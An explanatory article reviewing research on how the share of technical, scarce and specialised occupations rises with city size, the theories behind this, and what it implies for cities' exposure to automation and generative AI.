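# City size, specialised jobs and exposure to automation

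## What do specialised work, city size and exposure to automation mean?

Software developers, chemists and managers make up a larger share of the workforce in a metropolitan area of several million people than in one of a hundred thousand, while cashiers make up a smaller share. Economists and geographers have long studied why the mix of jobs varies with city size, and some researchers now use these differences to estimate which cities automation (the use of machines and software for tasks that people used to do) will affect most. Researchers who look at robots and routine software find smaller cities more exposed, while most of those who look at generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request) find larger cities more exposed.

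Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, ask whether specialisation protects workers in large cities from automation or exposes them to it, a question behind much of this work. A large city brings many people and firms together, so its workers can divide labour more finely and each can become very good at a narrow kind of work. That could protect them if the narrow work is hard for a machine. But dividing labour also breaks work into separate, well-defined pieces, which machines take over more easily. Specialisation alone does not show which effect will be stronger. Detroit specialised in making cars and went into decline, while the San Francisco Bay Area specialised in information technology and kept growing after the dot-com crash.

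### Four meanings of specialisation

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "specialisation" for at least four things.

An occupation can be specialised because it draws heavily on a few skills and only slightly on the rest. Frank and colleagues measure this from ratings of how important each skill is to each occupation. They divide each rating by the sum of the occupation's ratings to get the skill's share of the total. If there were only four skills, an occupation with ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 1 would give each skill a share of 25%, and one with ratings of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give its main skill a share of 77%. The second occupation is more specialised, however many people work in it.

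Other researchers call an occupation specialised when it is rare. Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, wanted to know whether workers in larger French cities divide labour more finely, but no survey recorded the tasks of workers across the whole economy. A standard list of tasks would be hard to write, since physicians and lawyers, for example, do such different work. Duranton and Jayet therefore used the official list of occupations and treated an occupation as more specialised the fewer workers it had compared with other occupations in the same sector. This measure is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, some titles on such a list are narrow while others cover several kinds of specialist. A rare occupation also does not necessarily need an unusual skill. Their example, taken from Adam Smith, is the porter, who in the eighteenth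 century could make a living only in a great town.

Cities can be specialised too, when their workers are concentrated in a few occupations. For example, two cities might each have 1,000 workers in the same ten occupations. If the first has 100 workers in every occupation, and the second has 910 in one occupation and ten in each of the others, the second is more specialised, even if its main occupation is an ordinary one such as cashier. Researchers usually measure this concentration with entropy, which is highest when workers are spread equally across occupations.

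Lastly, a worker can be specialised compared with other people who have the same job title. *Town and city jobs* (Kok, 2013) gives the example of a doctor in a small rural town who treats heart attacks and also delivers babies. In a large city, two different doctors do this work. Kok measures specialisation by counting the tasks that a worker does only sometimes or rarely, reasoning that every side task takes time away from the main ones. By this measure, a scientist who also organises meetings is less specialised than one who only does research.

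Writers often mix these meanings. In a single article, Frank and colleagues use the word for the skills of occupations, the spread of a city's workers over occupations and the city's pooled skills. Each can change without the others. If two doctors in a town agree that one will take the heart patients and the other the births, both become more specialised, but the town's employment figures don't change as long as statisticians record both as physicians.

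From here on, an occupation is specialised if its importance ratings are concentrated on a few skills, and scarce if it has few workers nationally. A city's job mix is the share of its workers in each occupation, and the mix is uneven if workers are concentrated in a few occupations. A within-occupation difference is a difference between cities in the tasks done by people with the same job title.

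### The two American data sources

Most American research on the subject joins two government data sources, one on where people work and one on what their occupations involve.

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS) estimates how many people work in each occupation in each metropolitan area. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, it covers about 830 occupations and about 530 areas, some of them nonmetropolitan. It leaves out the self-employed, household workers, the armed forces and most of farming. The Bureau pools six half-yearly rounds from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, about two thirds of which respond. For every workplace that did not answer or was never in the sample, the Bureau estimates the staffing from similar workplaces that did answer, typically ten, matched by industry, area, ownership, size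 and date. A figure for a scarce occupation in a small city can therefore depend a good deal on these estimates. Because the answers span three years, the figures are also a poor guide to sudden changes.

The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that describes about 900 occupations by their tasks, skills, abilities and knowledge. Its ratings come from several sources, including people who do the jobs, occupational experts and job advertisements. Eight trained analysts rate how important each of 35 skills is to an occupation, from 1 ("Not Important") to 5 ("Extremely Important"), and O*NET publishes the average. Its public website converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a 3 becomes 50.

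A skill's importance to an occupation is different from the level of that skill the occupation requires. In O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but the level required is 70 out of 100 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals. Frank and colleagues' measure of specialisation uses only importance, so it doesn't capture this difference.

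Researchers combine the sources to estimate the skills that a city's workers use. They take the city's job mix from the OEWS data and average the O*NET ratings of its occupations, giving more weight to those with more workers. The estimate misses skill differences within an occupation because, as *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (Howell, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains, the OEWS data contain nothing on them and the O*NET ratings do not vary by region. Kok's rural doctor and a big-city doctor with the same title get identical ratings, so any difference between cities in the estimate comes entirely from the job mix.

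O*NET's ratings also go out of date. The O*NET 31.0 release has new skill ratings for 157 of the 900 occupations, and the rest have older ones. Howell and colleagues built their own dataset from 433.6 million online job advertisements, partly to get around these limits.

### Where a city begins and ends

A city here means a metropolitan area, which is an urban core and the places whose residents commute to it. The municipality of Boston, for instance, is only part of the city of Boston in this sense. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget builds metropolitan areas out of whole counties, and the Census Bureau's *About Metropolitan and Micropolitan Statistical Areas* sets out the rules. Each metropolitan area must contain an urban area of at least 50,000 people. The counties that hold this core are the central counties. An outlying county joins them if at least a quarter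 of its employed residents work in the central counties, or if people who live in the central counties hold at least a quarter of its jobs. The United States had 387 metropolitan areas under the July 2023 boundaries.

Some researchers use a larger unit, made up of neighbouring areas with strong commuting ties, which the Census Bureau's *Metropolitan and Micropolitan Statistical Area Glossary* calls a combined statistical area. Areas qualify if two percentages add up to 15 or more: the share of workers living in the smaller area who work in the larger one, and the share of jobs in the smaller area held by residents of the larger one. Frank and colleagues count each combined area as a single city and use a metropolitan area on its own only where it belongs to no combined area.

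Treating two neighbouring medium-sized cities as one large city can change the measured effect of city size. City boundaries also move as commuting changes, so figures for the same city in different decades may cover different counties. City size can mean population or total employment, and Frank and colleagues use the latter.

### How the number of jobs changes with city size

To compare occupations across cities of very different sizes, researchers fit a scaling relation:

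workers in the occupation = constant × (city size)^β

The constant reflects how common the occupation is in general. The exponent β (beta) describes how the number of workers in the occupation changes with city size. Researchers usually estimate β as the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of the logarithm of the number of workers against the logarithm of city size, with one point for each city.

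If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as many workers in the occupation, and the occupation's share of all jobs is the same everywhere. The share rises with city size if β is above 1 (a superlinear relation) and falls if β is below 1 (a sublinear relation).

Suppose β is 1.2 for an occupation that employs 1,000 of a city's 100,000 workers, or 1%. In a city with 200,000 workers, the relation predicts about 2,300 workers in that occupation (1,000 × 2^1.2), or 1.15% of the total. In a city ten times as large as the first, the share would be about 1.6%. An exponent that looks close to 1 can therefore produce a sizeable difference in share between a small city and a very large one. The value of 1.2 is within the range of 0.94 to 1.39 that Frank and colleagues measured for broad groups of occupations. When city size means total employment, the shares in every city must add up to 100%, so if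 some shares rise with city size, others must fall.

Researchers often write that an occupation with a high β "grows faster" with city size, but this is easy to misread. The relation compares different cities at one date and does not describe how any city or occupation changes over time. If every city lost a tenth of its chemists, the constant would fall by a tenth and β would not change.

The exponent also doesn't show what happens when a particular city grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, followed the built-up area of 19 cities. Over time, each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population, an exponent of 1. When they compared the same cities at a single date, the exponents were between 0.5 and 0.7. They show that the exponent across cities equals the average of the cities' own exponents plus two terms, which depend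 on whether larger cities start from a different level than smaller ones and whether they respond differently to growth. The two kinds of exponent agree only if these terms are zero or cancel out.

The gap was even wider for total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas. The exponent across cities was 1.13 in 2006, but the average exponent for individual cities over time was between 4 and 5, which also reflects decades of rising pay. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019), a study of 275 Chinese cities, also reports that built-up area scaled differently across cities and over time. So a town that doubled its population would not automatically acquire the job mix of a city twice its original size.

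### Exposure, adoption and job loss

An exposure score estimates how far a technology could do or change the tasks of an occupation. The best-known scores for generative AI come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. Human judges and a language model rated the activities that O*NET lists for each occupation, counting an activity as exposed if a tool built on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is the proportion of its work that counts as exposed. By this measure, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

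City exposure is the average of these scores over a city's workers. If half of a city's workers are in an occupation with a score of 0.8 and half in one with a score of 0.2, the city's exposure is 0.5. Since the occupation scores are the same everywhere, exposure can differ between cities only because their job mixes differ. The scores depend on the technology. Older measures gave the highest scores to jobs that involve low-skill manual work or require engineering skills, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes, whereas generative AI scores are highest for well-paid office and professional work. Scores for the same technology also go out of date. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study that repeated the 2023 test with three newer AI models as judges, and the average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6.

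A high exposure score does not mean that anyone uses the technology. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Twelve per cent used generative AI at work, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among those who had a university-level education, did more abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions. Two cities with equal exposure could therefore adopt AI at quite different rates if their workers or employers differ in these ways.

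Adoption need not change what a job consists of, at least at first. Henseke found no detectable effect of adoption on the task changes workers reported. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few people had used the tools for long, so this is weak evidence about later years.

A job can change a great deal without disappearing. Frank and colleagues give the example of bank tellers in the United States. Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but they also made branches cheaper to open and run. Banks therefore opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent more of their time advising customers. For this reason, Frank and colleagues treat their estimates for cities, which they call "expected job impact", as an upper limit on unemployment from automation.

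Exposure scores also cannot separate workers whom a technology replaces from workers whom it makes more productive. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) rejects AI exposure as a measure of harm partly for this reason, because in many cases high exposure seems to go with rising wages. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that most studies comparing more and less exposed occupations have found no clear relative fall in employment since generative AI spread, but mainly argues that these estimates are imprecise and could be compatible with substantial displacement. Lund and colleagues describe one study that did find a fall in employment in highly exposed occupations, between early 2023 and early 2025, using scores that tracked the abilities of newer models.

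## Which jobs become more common in larger cities, and by how much?

The share of employment in technical jobs rises most steeply with city size. Frank and colleagues grouped American occupations by the skills they need and found that, in 2014, the number of technical workers scaled with city size with an exponent of 1.39. By that estimate, technical workers make up about two and a half times as large a share of the workforce in a city with a million workers as in a city with 100,000. The share of managers and professionals rises much less, and the share of cashiers, clerks and entertainers falls slightly. Duranton and Jayet, who sorted French occupations by scarcity instead of skill, found that scarce occupations also become more common in larger cities, though less steeply.

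### Five groups of occupations

The American estimates cover about 700 occupations in 380 cities, with city size measured by total employment. Frank and colleagues sorted the occupations into five groups of jobs that need similar skills. They used O*NET's importance ratings for 230 "skills", which in their article also include abilities, fields of knowledge, work activities and working conditions such as time spent sitting. They formed the groups with k-means clustering, a standard procedure that treats each occupation as a point with 230 coordinates, one for each rating, and divides the points into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group lie close together. The procedure uses no information about cities, so it doesn't force the groups to scale differently with city size.

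They then added up each group's workers in every city and fitted the scaling relation to the totals. Dividing both sides of the relation by city size gives the group's share of jobs, which is proportional to (city size)^(β − 1), where β is the fitted exponent. The technical group's share is therefore 10^0.39, or about 2.5, times as high in a city ten times as large.

| Group | Examples | β | Share in a city twice as large | Share in a city ten times as large |
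|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | software developers, engineers, chemists | 1.39 | × 1.31 | × 2.5 |
| Managerial and professional | financial managers, lawyers, teachers | 1.08 | × 1.06 | × 1.2 |
| Service, clerical and entertainment | cashiers, office clerks, musicians | 0.94 | × 0.96 | × 0.87 |

The other two groups have exponents within 0.03 of 1, so their shares hardly change with city size. One consists mostly of technicians, health workers and the emergency services, and the other of machine operators, drivers and building workers.

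Because the result could depend on the number of groups, Frank and colleagues repeated the analysis with three, four, six and seven groups and found the same pattern. They also repeated the sorting and fitting on random samples of the occupations, from 10% of them upwards, with 100 trials at each sample size, and one group still scaled faster than the rest. The technical group's exponent is also close to the 1.34 that Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 for jobs in private research and development.

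The tasks that workers do show a similar pattern. Frank and colleagues correlated each kind of task's share of a city's work with the logarithm of city size. The correlation is 0.67 for mental tasks, such as analysing data and making decisions, and −0.37 for a category made up largely of physical tasks, such as moving objects and controlling machines. It is only 0.13 for dealing with other people, which includes selling, caring and teaching. When they classified tasks by how routine they are, the correlation was 0.50 for non-routine analytic work, −0.49 for routine manual work, and only −0.14 for routine office-type work, such as recording information and checking compliance with standards. These correlations measure how closely cities follow a trend, not how steep it is, so they can't replace the exponents.

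### Single occupations

Occupations in the same group can have very different exponents. Frank and colleagues also estimated an exponent for each of about 480 occupations, and the following table gives some of them. The last column is the change in share that each exponent implies.

| Occupation | β | Share in a city ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers, applications | 1.304 | × 2.01 |
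| Computer systems analysts | 1.277 | × 1.89 |
| Financial analysts | 1.270 | × 1.86 |
| Lawyers | 1.226 | × 1.68 |
| Security guards | 1.161 | × 1.45 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.111 | × 1.29 |
| General and operations managers | 1.024 | × 1.06 |
| Retail salespersons | 0.904 | × 0.80 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.901 | × 0.80 |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.855 | × 0.72 |
| Cashiers | 0.854 | × 0.71 |
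| Industrial machinery mechanics | 0.773 | × 0.59 |

Lawyers and elementary school teachers are both in the group with the exponent of 1.08. Frank and colleagues call this group "managerial", but it also includes social workers, librarians and clergy, and many of these jobs are less common in larger cities. The group's modest exponent is therefore an average across business and legal jobs that concentrate in large cities and education and welfare jobs that do not.

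Some jobs that concentrate in large cities are not highly skilled, such as parking attendant (with an exponent of 1.174), bill collector (1.129) and customer service representative (1.069). Some skilled jobs become relatively less common as cities grow. Pharmacists and dentists have exponents below 1, as do most kinds of teacher.

### Do specialised occupations have larger exponents?

Frank and colleagues report that occupations with more specialised skills tend to have larger exponents. They sum up each skill's share p of an occupation's ratings in a single number, the normalised entropy:

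−(sum of p × log p) ÷ log(number of skills)

The result is 1 if all skills are equally important, and it falls towards 0 as the total becomes concentrated in one skill. If an occupation had only four skills, with 77% of the total on one and the rest split equally among the others, the result would be 0.57.

Real occupations differ far less than this, because almost every job draws on a large number of the 230 skills to some degree. The most specialised occupation, statistician, has a value of 0.949, and the least specialised ones are at about 0.985.

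The ranking shows this tendency, but only loosely. Of the 100 most specialised occupations, 32 have an exponent above 1. Among those ranked 301 to 400, only a few do, such as parking attendants and shipping clerks. But most of the 100 most specialised occupations have exponents below 1, including statisticians (0.748), actuaries (0.756) and court reporters (0.637).

The ranking also does not put technical jobs at the top. Telemarketers, people who sell securities, and loan clerks come right after statisticians, and crossing guards are 34th. Chemists, whom Frank and colleagues give as an example of a "highly specialized" job, are 226th, and computer systems analysts, who have one of the largest exponents, are 200th. How technical an occupation is therefore seems to predict its exponent better than how few skills it relies on. Office jobs fill much of the top and manual jobs much of the bottom,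 so the link between specialisation and large exponents may partly reflect a difference between office and manual work.

### Why scarce occupations have low exponents in the American data

The technical group has an exponent of 1.39, but every technical occupation in the ranking has a smaller one. The largest is 1.304, for application software developers, and the exponent for chemists is 0.881. This pattern would be nearly impossible if every city had a figure for every occupation. At any given city size, the slope of a total is the weighted average of the slopes of its parts, so it can't be steeper than the steepest part.

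The likely explanation is that cities with no recorded workers in an occupation drop out of the fit, because zero has no logarithm. If one worker in 10,000 is a chemist, a city with 30,000 workers would have three chemists on average, but many cities of that size would have none on record. The small cities that stay in the fit are those with unusually many chemists, perhaps because of a chemical plant. They raise the left-hand end of the fitted line, which flattens it and lowers the exponent. When researchers add up the workers in a whole group of occupations, few cities have a total of zero, so the bias mostly disappears.

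If this is right, the low exponents of scarce occupations are weak evidence of where those jobs are. The figures for common occupations are much more reliable, because nearly every city has cashiers, truck drivers and elementary school teachers. The bias would also help explain why most of the 480 or so exponents are below 1, although the average over a city's whole workforce has to be about 1. It may weaken the link between specialisation and large exponents, since statisticians, actuaries and court reporters are scarce.

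### Scarce occupations in French cities

Duranton and Jayet largely avoid this problem by comparing whole classes of cities. They used a sample of the 1990 French census that covers a quarter of full-time workers, about 4.3 million of them in 360 urban areas. They sorted these areas by population into seven classes, from 222 towns with fewer than 20,000 people up to Paris alone.

The French list has 454 occupations. In each of 109 sectors, Duranton and Jayet ranked the occupations by number of workers and divided the list into four equal-sized groups, from the most common occupations to the scarcest. Secretary is the most common occupation in the whole sample, with 3.6% of workers, and the scarcest include glass blowers, crew masters on fishing boats and archivists in private firms. On average, the five most common occupations in a sector account for about half of its workers, and more than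 50 others account for the rest.

A simple count could mislead, because a large city might have many scarce occupations only because it has sectors that use them. Duranton and Jayet therefore estimated a logit model, which gives the probability that a worker in a sector holds a particular occupation in a particular city. The probability depends on three things:

- the size of the sector in that city
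- the size of the occupation in that sector
- an extra term for each combination of city class and scarcity group

If scarce occupations were spread over cities in the same way as common ones, all the extra terms would be zero.

The terms for occupational scarcity and city size are not zero, and they follow the expected order almost perfectly. In the 2004 draft of the article, the term for the scarcest group of occupations is −0.208 in cities of 300,000 to 2 million people, −0.414 in cities of 80,000 to 150,000, and −0.524 in the smallest towns, compared with zero in Paris. These terms are logarithms, so −0.524 means that, relative to the most common occupations in the same sector, the scarcest are about 1.7 times as frequent in Paris as in the smallest towns. Much of the change occurs among the largest cities. The relative frequency in Paris is 1.23 times that in the next size class down,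 while the two smallest classes hardly differ.

The ratio of 1.7 is large, but Paris has roughly 500 times as many workers as the average town in the lowest size class of the census sample. Over that range, the ratio corresponds to a gap of only about 0.08 between the exponents of the scarcest and the most common occupations, compared with 0.45 between technical and service jobs in the American data. The two gaps are not fully comparable, because Duranton and Jayet remove the effect of each city's mix of sectors and Frank and colleagues do not. Even so, they suggest that scarcity alone is a much weaker guide than technical content to which jobs concentrate in large cities.

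Duranton and Jayet tried several ways to make the result go away:

- **Sector.** The ratio between Paris and the smallest towns is 1.9 in manufacturing, 1.5 in business services and 1.4 in consumer services. The French list divides manual work much more finely than office work. Blue-collar workers are under a quarter of the workforce but take up more than half of the entries, so the list probably misses some specialisation in services.
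- **Managers.** Firms may put their managers in large cities for reasons unrelated to how finely workers divide labour, and managers can be scarce within a sector. When they compared occupations only within five broad categories, such as managers and blue-collar workers, the ratio fell to about 1.4.
- **Age.** If people moved into scarce occupations by learning on the job, and learned faster in large cities, workers under 30 should show little difference between cities. The ratio for them is about 1.6, nearly as high as for everyone.
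- **A different measure of scarcity.** They also ranked occupations by the share of their national workforce that a sector employs, in case some job titles are simply broader than others. The ratio was about 1.5.

The estimate of 1.7 is therefore at the upper end of a range that starts at about 1.4, and scarce occupations are more common in larger cities across the whole range. The check on managers matters most because part of the original difference came from the concentration of managers in large cities, and Frank and colleagues directly measure this kind of difference in job mix.

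### Why the exponents are approximations

The shares of all job groups in a city must add up to 100%, and exponents as different as 1.39 and 0.94 cannot satisfy this at every city size. For example, a city of 100,000 workers might have 4% in technical jobs, 30% in managerial or professional jobs, and 66% in all other jobs. If, for simplicity, the last group has an exponent of 0.94, the relation predicts shares of 9.8%, 36.1% and 57.5% in a city ten times as large, which add up to 103%. In a city a hundred times as large, the total is more than 117%.

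The predicted total is a sum of terms of the form c × (city size)^(β − 1). Plotted against the logarithm of city size, this sum curves upwards unless all the exponents are 1, so it can equal 100% at no more than two city sizes. The lines must therefore bend somewhere, either because the technical share rises less steeply among the largest cities or because the other shares fall faster. The exponents are averages over the range of cities in the data, so the change in share for a tenfold difference in size is more reliable than for a hundredfold difference.

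The estimates also depend on the fitting method, especially for technical jobs. The usual straight-line fit gives every city equal weight, so the many small cities have the most influence. Frank and colleagues repeated their estimates with five statistical models that Leitão and colleagues had proposed in 2016, which make different assumptions about how cities scatter around the line. One of them, the "person model", assigns each worker independently to a city with a probability proportional to (city size)^β. This gives large cities, where most workers are, much more weight.

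For the technical group, the five models give exponents of 1.38, 1.25, 1.29, 1.28 and 1.13, with the lowest from the person model. In a city ten times as large, the technical share would be about 2.4 times as high with an exponent of 1.38, but only 1.35 times as high with 1.13. The person model gives large cities more weight, so its lower exponent is consistent with the technical share rising less steeply among the largest cities, as the adding-up problem suggests it might.

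Frank and colleagues conclude that the technical group is significantly superlinear in every model. This claim is a little strong, since in three of the five models the estimate is less than two standard errors above 1. The order of the groups is better supported. The technical group has the highest exponent in all five models, and the managerial group is second, with exponents between 1.06 and 1.08. The service group's exponents are between 0.94 and 0.97.

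### City boundaries, industries and time

City boundaries are another source of uncertainty. The published article by Frank and colleagues treats each combined area as one city. But an earlier version with the same number of cities calls them all metropolitan areas, and its supplement lists San Francisco separately from San Jose and Denver separately from Boulder, although each pair belongs to one combined area. San Jose has many technical workers for its size. Joining it to San Francisco would move those workers from a medium-sized city to a very large one, which would tend to raise the technical exponent.

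Duranton and Jayet tested the effect of boundaries by replacing their urban areas with 341 employment areas, which cover the whole country and cut Paris into several pieces. The ratio between the largest and smallest places rose to about 1.9, partly because the smallest areas now included the countryside. It was also about 1.9 across France's 36,500 municipalities. Across its 22 regions the pattern became irregular, with no clear order among mid-sized regions. The choice of boundaries therefore changes the size of the effect, but scarce occupations remain more common in larger places as long as the units are no bigger than a local labour market.

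Large cities may have more technical workers because of their size or because software and finance firms happen to be there. The American exponents are not corrected for industry, so some of the high exponent for technical jobs may be due to industries that cluster in a few large cities. The French results do separate size from industry, at least for scarcity, because they compare occupations within the same sector, and scarce occupations are still more common in large cities.

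Both sets of estimates are also old. The French data are from 1990 and the American data from 2014, before generative AI and widespread remote work. Each set compares cities in a single year, so neither shows how the job mix of a growing city will change.

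## Why would a larger city support more specialised jobs?

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book I, Chapter 3) that people can specialise in one narrow trade only if enough customers are within reach to buy what they make. His example is a nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year of 300 days. In the remote Highlands of Scotland, a nailer could not have sold even one day's output in a year. A country smith therefore did every kind of ironwork, and a country carpenter also made furniture, wheels, ploughs and carts.

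The same reasoning applies to services. Suppose a surgeon who does only one kind of operation needs a population of 200,000 to stay busy. A city of 100,000 supports no such surgeon, and a city of 2 million supports ten. The number rises in steps, so a city of 390,000 still supports only one, about half as many per head as a city of 200,000.

On average, cities have half a surgeon fewer than would match their population exactly. Cities of around 400,000 would have 1.5 instead of 2, a shortfall of 25%. For cities of around 4 million, the shortfall is only 2.5%. A threshold therefore makes an occupation's share rise steeply in cities near the threshold size and hardly at all in much larger ones.

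Smith's "market" can extend beyond a city's population because some goods can travel. Six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as 100 men with 50 wagons and 400 horses, so he expected trades to subdivide first on coasts and navigable rivers. City size therefore matters most for work that people have to do close to the customer.

### Duranton and Jayet's model

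Duranton and Jayet turned Smith's argument into a model that predicts which occupations depend most on city size. In the model, an industry combines tasks in fixed proportions to make its product, so extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. One task is central, such as driving trucks in road transport, and the others are peripheral, such as repairing the trucks, loading cargo and taking orders.

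Each worker chooses to be a generalist or a specialist. Generalists can do every task and divide their time freely, but they are less productive at peripheral tasks than at the central one. Specialists can do only one peripheral task but are more productive at it than a generalist is at any task. The model assumes this gain from specialising rather than explaining it, though Duranton and Jayet suggest it could come from longer training. The number of specialists must be a whole number.

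Local demand determines how many specialists can make a living. In one of Duranton and Jayet's numerical examples, a generalist working full time on one task produces 0.4 units and a specialist produces 2. If local demand is below 0.4 units, a specialist would earn less than a generalist, so generalists do the task alongside their other work. Above 0.4 units, one specialist can earn at least as much as a generalist. A second enters only when demand reaches 4 units, because two specialists with too little work would undercut each other until the price fell to zero. After that, every 2 extra units of demand support another specialist, and generalists do whatever is left over.

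| Units of the task needed | Specialists | Generalists needed for the rest | Specialists as a share of workers on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 3.9 | 1 | 4.75 | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 39.9 | 19 | 4.75 | 80% |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The leftover work never needs more than five generalists, however large the city is. Just before a new specialist enters, generalists are most of the workers on the task in a small city but only a fifth in a city ten times as large. The specialists' share therefore rises with city size on average, although it dips before each new specialist enters. Because of these dips, Duranton and Jayet prove the result only for an average over a range of market sizes.

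A census does not record who is a specialist in this sense, so the model also has to link specialists to scarce occupations. The industry needs the same number of units of every task. In the example, 40 units of the central task take 40 generalists, but 40 units of the peripheral task take only 20 specialists. Specialists are therefore scarcer, and the more productive they are, the fewer the industry needs. Highly productive specialists are also the hardest to keep busy in a small market, because each one can do so much work. The model therefore predicts that scarce occupations have a larger share of jobs in larger cities, and that this share increases most for the scarcest occupations. The French census shows roughly this pattern.

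The link between scarce and specialised work holds only if peripheral tasks do not take more labour than the central one. The model also treats each city as a closed economy. Duranton and Jayet argue that most tasks cannot be traded between cities, with brain surgery as an exception, but they admit that the assumption is weaker for goods. A factory that sells to the whole country does not depend on how many people live nearby. In that case, they argue, the size of the local industry rather than the city limits how far workers can specialise.

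### Coordination costs as the limit

Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, that market size usually does not limit specialisation. Most large cities have many paediatricians, psychiatrists and copy editors with almost the same skills, so the market is large enough for them to divide the work more finely. Becker and Murphy think the cost of coordinating specialists prevents this. Parents often do not know what is wrong with a sick child, so if every paediatrician treated only one disease, a family would have to see several. Team members may also shirk, misunderstand each other or hold out for a larger share of the proceeds, and these problems grow with the number of specialists.

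In their model, a team of n workers divides up the tasks needed to make a product, and each worker does 1/n of them. Output per worker rises with n because workers get better at their tasks when they have fewer of them, but the coordination cost per worker rises too. The best team size is the point where adding another worker would raise the cost per worker by as much as the output per worker.

Suppose that in a team of n workers, output per worker is √n and the coordination cost per worker is 0.1 × n. Output minus coordination cost is then highest, per worker, at n = 25. In a town with ten workers, all ten should join one team, and market size limits the division of labour. A town with 1,000 workers would have 40 teams of 25 and a city with 100,000 would have 4,000, but the division of labour would be the same in both. If the coordination cost fell by half, the best team size would rise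 to 100.

Smith's argument predicts that labour becomes more finely divided as a city's market grows. In Becker and Murphy's model, once a city has more workers than the best team size, further growth adds teams of the same kind, unless it also makes coordination easier. They think large cities may do this because specialists are easier to coordinate in densely populated places. Since specialisation could rise with city size on either view, the French pattern does not show which is right.

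The many similar paediatricians count more against Smith's view than against Duranton and Jayet's model. Becker and Murphy assume that people can divide work without limit, so any two workers with the same skills have missed a chance to specialise further. Duranton and Jayet start with a fixed list of tasks, and their model predicts that large cities have many specialists of the same kind. The more realistic assumption probably varies by trade.

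### Division of labour inside Brazilian firms

A census shows which occupations a city has, but not how each firm divides its work. Tian (2021), in *Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities*, used Brazilian government records from 2006 to 2014 that link workers to their employers. The records sort jobs into more than 2,500 occupations, and Tian counted the occupations at each manufacturing plant, excluding managers and supervisors. This count measures the division of labour only if plants with more occupations give each worker a narrower job. Tian cites a German survey in which they did.

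Plants in larger cities have more occupations. When Tian controls only for industry and year, a 1% increase in city size goes with 0.058% more occupations per plant. This falls to 0.025% with added controls such as the plant's size and skill mix, the state, and the size of the local industry. A plant in São Paulo would have about 19% more occupations than a similar one in Itaperuna, a medium-sized city. Tian measures city size by population density, so the estimate could reflect the closeness of people and firms as much as their number.

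The link between city size and specialised jobs is about as strong in single-plant firms, and in industries with standard products such as ready-mixed concrete, sugar and ice, as it is elsewhere. This suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because plants in large cities make a wider range of products or belong to firms that spread functions over several sites. Tian's 2019 draft also found the link in export-intensive industries, which depend less on local customers. Local demand alone doesn't easily explain this result, which fits better with the idea that dividing labour costs less in large cities.

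Tian then used a model to estimate how much of large cities' productivity advantage comes from the division of labour. In the model, complex production gains more from specialisation, and dividing labour is cheaper in larger cities. Firms choose where to locate and how finely to divide their work. In the fitted model, a city twice as large is about 6.3% more productive. Without the effect of the division of labour, the figure is about 5.2%, so the division of labour accounts for 17% of the advantage. About half of that share comes from complex firms choosing larger cities, and the other half from any given firm dividing its work more finely in a larger city.

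The 17% depends on the model's assumptions, but Tian also tested whether easier coordination matters. Between 2012 and 2014, a national programme extended Brazil's main broadband network. Using data on about 92,000 plants, Tian compared those within 250 kilometres of the new cables with those further away. The number of occupations rose by about 1.4% more in plants near the cables, and the effect was stronger in larger cities and in more complex industries. The share of managers fell, which Tian interprets as a sign that work had become easier to coordinate.

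Before the cables arrived, the number of occupations was changing similarly in both groups, which makes it more likely that broadband caused the difference. But Tian did not observe which plants connected, and faster internet may have affected them in other ways, for example by helping them find customers. The experiment is good evidence that communication technology affects the division of labour, but weaker evidence that city size does, because the plants stayed in the same cities.

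### Explanations that need no gain from specialising

Large cities could have more technical and scarce jobs even if dividing labour brought no benefit, because skilled people may prefer to live there. In the lecture slides *Labor Markets and Non-Pecuniary Externalities*, Ponzetto (2012) gives three possible reasons for this preference: a wider pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, better amenities, and the chance for both members of a couple to find suitable jobs. The slides include Costa and Kahn's finding that, among American couples in which both partners are college-educated, the share living in large cities rose by about 10 percentage points between 1970 and 1990.

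Costa and Kahn compared this rise with the change for unrelated educated men and women, who do not have to find two jobs in the same place. The rise for couples was 6.7 points larger, but only 2 of those points were specific to educated couples. Even those 2 points are not clearly a rival explanation. If educated couples choose large cities because both partners can find specialised jobs there, their choice is partly a result of the division of labour.

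Preferences for city life also don't easily explain why scarce manual jobs are more common in large cities. Duranton and Jayet found that scarce occupations were still more common in Paris when they compared occupations only within broad categories, such as blue-collar workers. This doesn't rule out sorting, because people with unusual skills in each category may choose large cities.

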